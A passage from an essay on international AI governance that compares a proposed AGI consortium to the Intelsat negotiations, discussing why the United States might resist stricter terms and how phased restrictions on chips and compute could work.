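But *v* would probably be much higher for AI, because a government might expect superintelligence to give it lasting superiority over every other state, which a satellite network could not do. *v* would also rise if the American lead grew. In the Intelsat talks, both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the United States could trade later influence for control of the early decisions. MacAskill's draft copies that arrangement, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If the United States expected to be further ahead by then, it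 would have little reason to accept stricter terms, and its allies would have less to offer in return.

The restrictions could come in stages. New chips could carry joint rules while old ones remained exempt, and members could move compute abroad as they built new sites. The United States would then give up its alternative over several years and could check at each stage whether its allies were keeping their promises. It could also stop at any stage, so its allies would have no firm protection in the early years, when the consortium might need to pause.
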